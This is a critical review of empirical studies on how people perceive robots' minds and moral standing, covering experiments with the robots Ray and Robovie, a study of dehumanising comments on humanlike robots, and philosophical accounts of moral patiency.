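In the first study, 422 Americans read a statement that Ray either had or lacked a particular attribute, such as authentic intelligence. They then watched a video of Ray and rated from 1 to 7 whether it had a mind, was capable of morality, could experience pain and was trustworthy. The four ratings were positively correlated with one another, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.51. Statements that Ray had an attribute led to higher ratings than statements that it lacked one, and the choice of attribute made no significant difference. Nearly all the average ratings were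 below the midpoint of the scale.

In the second study, 400 other people watched either Ray or a woman give almost the same introduction. The woman scored about 5.5 on the four ratings combined, and Ray about 2.9. Participants also wanted to keep Ray at a greater social distance. But the four ratings correlated slightly more strongly for the woman than for the robot, so the tendency to rate all four alike isn't specific to robots. People seem to expect less of a robot on the same scale, which is a weaker claim than saying they have a separate set of expectations for it.

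When 42 students met Ray or the woman in person, none of the four ratings of Ray was significantly correlated with any other, unlike in the online studies. Many students rated Ray very low for pain but high for mind or moral agency. Banks points out that these students differed from the online participants, and that Ray's hissing air-driven "muscles" and darting eyes unsettled some of them. The sample was also very small. If about 21 students met Ray, a correlation had to reach about 0.43 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed correlations like those found online.

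Evidence is mixed on how firmly the category fixes people's expectations. In *Forms and Frames* (Banks, Koban and Chauveau, 2021), 117 students spent five minutes with Ray chatting, doing a task or playing. Their judgments of its mind and morality didn't differ between these activities, which is what one would expect if they had formed those judgments beforehand. But with about 39 students in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. By contrast, *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people were far more likely to think a realistic humanoid robot could act independently and feel emotions if it had eyes. So people don't expect the same mind in every robot, and a designer can change their expectations with a single feature.

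### Unfair to the robot, though it feels nothing

Gary's participants also answered questions about fairness. They imagined that the rock garden had won an award, and said whether Robovie's name should be on it. They then answered the same questions about Lauren, an imaginary woman who had helped Matt exactly as Robovie did. The table gives the percentage who said yes, with two figures in the last column because both groups answered about Lauren.

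| Question | Robovie, acting by itself | Robovie, remotely controlled | Lauren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the name be on the award? | 83.3% | 62.5% | 91.7% and 100% |
| Would leaving it off be unfair to Robovie or Lauren? | 66.7% | 33.3% | 83.3% and 95.8% |
| Could Robovie or Lauren experience the unfairness? | 12.5% | 4.2% | 100% and 100% |

Two thirds of the people who thought Robovie acted by itself said that leaving its name off an award would be unfair to it, but only one in eight said that it could experience the unfairness. This looks like the in-between standing that follows from the argument. Few people would say that leaving a tool off an award was unfair to the tool, and everyone thought that Lauren would feel the slight.

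Gary nevertheless found only "minimal support" for a unique moral status, because participants reasoned about Robovie and Lauren in the same way. When they thought it unfair to leave a name off, they mostly cited what Robovie or Lauren had contributed. When they considered whether Robovie or Lauren could experience the unfairness, they mostly cited emotions, or whether each was a person or a technology. On a scale from 0 to 6, they had rated the self-acting Robovie's ability to remember things at 4.5 and its ability to feel emotions at 0.9. By ordinary standards, then, it can be unfair to deny credit to something that contributes but doesn't feel, even though it can't experience the unfairness. People might say much the same of a co-author who had died before the paper was published.

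An earlier experiment in the same series supports the same conclusion. Eighty people gave Robovie more credit when they believed it acted by itself, and the amount of agency they saw in it fully accounted for the difference. They seem to have been responding to what they thought this robot could do, more than to the fact that it was a robot.

It is also unclear how much participants were expressing concern for Robovie when they used the word "unfair". One participant compared crediting it to listing the tools and methods used in an experiment, which is done to be honest with readers. A third of the participants thought it unfair not to credit a robot that somebody else was controlling. Gary interviewed them at a university, where people take rules about credit unusually seriously.

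### Being kind by treating a robot as a person

In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks (2021) studied how people imagine wronging or benefiting a robot. Each of 442 Americans watched a video of one of three robots. One resembled a human, one a six-legged spider and one a one-eyed machine, but all had the same voice and script. Participants then wrote short stories about someone treating the robot in particular ways, such as caringly, unfairly, loyally or oppressively, and Banks sorted the answers into themes.

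In stories about fairness, the most common theme was treating the robot as a human, for example by giving it "the same respect they would give to anyone they encounter on the street". In stories about unfairness, the most common theme was separating the robot from people. One writer imagined a sign that refused entry to AI. Another imagined a restaurant hostess asking a party of four that included a robot whether they meant three. In stories about harm, people mocked the robot by calling it a can opener or a microwave.

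Banks concludes that people imagine moral treatment of a robot as applying human norms to it, and immoral treatment as rejecting those norms or applying the norms for machines. This is a problem for the argument that a separate category could support moral standing, because in most of these stories people deny robots standing by setting them apart from humans and grant it by ignoring that boundary.

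Some details suggest wrongs specific to robots. Participants thought it unfair to void a robot's warranty or deny the robot power, and they imagined people corrupting it with bad information. Banks compares violating the warranty to violating a human's right to healthcare, since both protect a body that needs repair. If people came to think this way, they might owe robots different things than they owe one another, but for similar reasons. However, most of these details were too rare for Banks to count as themes.

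We can't tell from the study how many people believe that a robot can be a moral patient. Participants were instructed to imagine a robot being cared for or harmed, and Banks excluded answers that rejected the idea altogether. A participant could also write a vivid story about a robot's suffering without believing that robots can suffer.

### A category that lowers standing

A separate category can have low moral standing. Sparrow raises a concern about the historical association between robots and slaves, and slave societies had firm expectations about how to treat slaves that allowed abuse.

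In *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*, Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018) found evidence that people treat robots worse than humans. They collected 535 YouTube comments on three very humanlike robots: Bina48, which looks like a Black woman, Yangyang, which looks Asian, and Nadine, which looks white. They kept the 328 that were in English, intelligible and about the video. Research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis marked a comment as dehumanising if it was objectifying, racist or abusive. For comparison, they did the same with comments on videos of the singer Beyoncé Knowles, the model Liu Wen and the actor Cameron Diaz.

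| Appearance | Dehumanising comments on the robot | Dehumanising comments on the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 42% | 11% |
| Asian | 36% | 17% |
| White | 18% | 13% |

Strait and colleagues report that all three robots received significantly more dehumanising comments than the women they were matched with. The result is doubtful for Nadine, because the 95% confidence interval includes zero. With 162 comments on the robot and 122 on Diaz, the robot's share of dehumanising comments could be anywhere from about 3 percentage points lower than Diaz's to 13 higher. The differences for Bina48 and Yangyang are clearer, but the researchers acknowledge that the women's fame may have attracted kinder comments than an unknown woman would get.

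Bina48 and Yangyang received about twice Nadine's share of dehumanising comments, which suggests that people didn't judge them only as robots. People may feel freer to abuse a machine because they see it as a robot, yet still choose their abuse by its apparent race. If so, a separate category would offer no protection from racism and could make it easier to express. However, there was only one robot of each appearance, so the differences might also come from the particular robots or videos.

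### Perceived and actual standing

Even if every premise of the argument were true, its conclusion would be about what people think. Banks separates three questions: whether a robot can be a moral patient, whether people should treat it as one, and whether they perceive it as one. The studies in this field address the third. A conclusion about what people owe a robot needs a further premise, and which premise it needs depends on what gives something moral standing.

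Many philosophers ground moral patiency in a being's capacities, above all the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. To conclude that the robot is a moral patient, they would need the premise that it has the relevant capacity, or at least that people's impressions are good evidence that it does. The experiments give little reason to trust those impressions. Gary's two groups watched the same video of the same robot, but changing the description of who controlled it doubled the share who thought it could be treated unfairly. A single sentence about Ray's attributes also changed how people rated it, though Ray was the same.

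People might also underestimate a robot's capacity to feel. Some philosophers think a robot might have inner processes that are comparable to emotion but that humans can't detect. So on a capacity view, the low ratings for pain wouldn't prove that a robot can't suffer.

Other philosophers base moral standing on social relations. Mark Coeckelbergh thinks that a robot may appear to someone as a "quasi-other", which makes its status a question of how people and robots relate. On this view, how people perceive robots matters directly. But its defenders still need the premise that these relations create obligations, and they must say which ones do. If any attitude counted, the comments that Strait and colleagues collected would mean that Bina48 deserves less consideration than Nadine because people are more contemptuous of it. By the same reasoning, a group of humans would deserve less consideration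 because others despise them. A relational theorist can reply that relations shaped by prejudice don't count, but then needs a standard for judging relations that doesn't come from people's existing attitudes.

People may also have reasons to treat a robot well even if it has no moral standing. Strait and colleagues worry that people who get used to dehumanising humanlike robots may go on to treat other people worse. That reason requires evidence that the habit spreads from robots to people, which a set of comments can't provide.

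The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks it would be wrong to give robots any moral status, because they would then compete with humans for resources. If she is right, evidence that people readily see robots as moral patients is a reason to build robots that don't give that impression.
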